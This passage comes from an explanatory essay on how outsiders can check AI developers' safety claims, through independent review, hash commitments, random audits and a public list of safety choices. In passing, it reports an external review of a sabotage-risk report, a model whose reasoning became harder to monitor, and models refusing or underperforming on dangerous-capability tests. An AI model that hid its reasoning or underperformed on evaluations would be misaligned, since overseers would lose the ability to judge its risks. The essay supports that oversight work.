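A regulator that has read the file can publish its own account of it, as the FDA does for new drugs. Readers can then check whether the company's summary is faithful to the file and whether a reviewer with no product to sell reached the same judgement. But the regulator has to write the account itself, unlike the German officials who copied passages from the glyphosate manufacturers' application.

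In AI, evaluators without a regulator's powers have done some of this. METR (2025) reports that it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risks and assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release in November 2025. In its May 2026 review, METR rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research but accepted the conclusion, a distinction that a company is unlikely to make in its own summary.

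### Fingerprints of files

A cryptographic commitment lets a company prove later that it hasn't changed a confidential file. The company runs the file through a public formula called a hash function, which produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. An auditor or court that sees the file years later can run the formula again and compare the result with the published string.

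If the file is short, such as a single test score, an outsider could work out its contents by trying every possible score until the strings match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file and keeping the number secret until the company reveals the file.

A matching fingerprint proves that the file is unchanged, but the company could have fingerprinted a false test record. To do so, it would have had to falsify the record before it knew what investigators would later ask.

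Anthropic already uses fingerprints for software flaws that it has found but not yet made public. Its online ledger at first shows only a fingerprint and a date for each flaw, and Anthropic adds details after notifying the software's maintainers. The delay is justified because when Anthropic described the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, developers had yet to fix over 99 percent of the flaws the model had found. According to the ledger, the listed date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the fingerprint. An outsider can therefore be sure only that the record existed by the day the fingerprint was published.

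Developers could do the same for the files behind their system cards. The cards change after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and two days later the company corrected some figures and revised its account of one set of safeguards. OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to its card for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies listed these changes, and anyone who had saved the first version could check the list against it. Outsiders can't save a copy of the confidential file, so a fingerprint would be more useful for that file than for the card.

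### Random audits

An auditor with access to the file doesn't have to check every claim in a 200-page card. Suppose 5 percent of the claims are misreported, and the auditor checks 30 chosen at random. The chance that all 30 are sound is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent, so the chance of finding at least one bad claim is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79

or 79 percent. Rarer errors require many more checks.

| Claims checked | Chance of finding an error if 5% are misreported | If 1% are misreported |
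|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A random audit is likely to expose a company that is careless or habitually dishonest, but it can easily miss a single crucial lie. If a card contains 300 claims and one is false, checking 30 at random gives a 10 percent chance of finding it. The auditor should therefore check every claim that the release decision depended on and sample the rest.

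The company must not choose the sample or know it in advance. It can help if the company first publishes a fingerprint of every test record. The auditor then picks records at random, and the company has to produce files that match the published fingerprints. The EU's code requires each Model Report to include random samples of the model's answers, but the company supplies them, so the AI Office has to trust that they are random.

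How a company chooses a sample matters more than people tend to think, and the sample's size matters less. Tom's Hardware complained in a headline that Anthropic's claims of thousands of severe software flaws relied on "just 198 manual reviews". If reviewers had picked those 198 flaws at random, the results would give a good estimate of how many of the thousands were real, but even 1,000 reviews would prove little if Anthropic had picked the most convincing flaws.

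### A public list of safety choices

None of these devices shows readers which decisions were matters of opinion. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers have to make a choice that science can't settle. At each point, developers would say what they had chosen and on what principle. The office could see which companies were outliers and ask them why, but it wouldn't tell developers what to choose.

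One example is from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurements could show how much monitorability was lost, but not how much loss is acceptable. Companies could fill in such a list with stock phrases, though even those would show that the company had made a choice. Martino Lena would leave the standard of justification open.

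The list would be most useful where companies handle the same problem differently. In a dangerous-capability test, a model may refuse a task that it could have done. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as successes, which could overstate the danger. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual training to refuse. It admits that this version still occasionally refused or underperformed, which could understate the danger. Both choices are defensible, but they make the two companies' scores measure different things, so a reader needs to know about them before comparing the scores.
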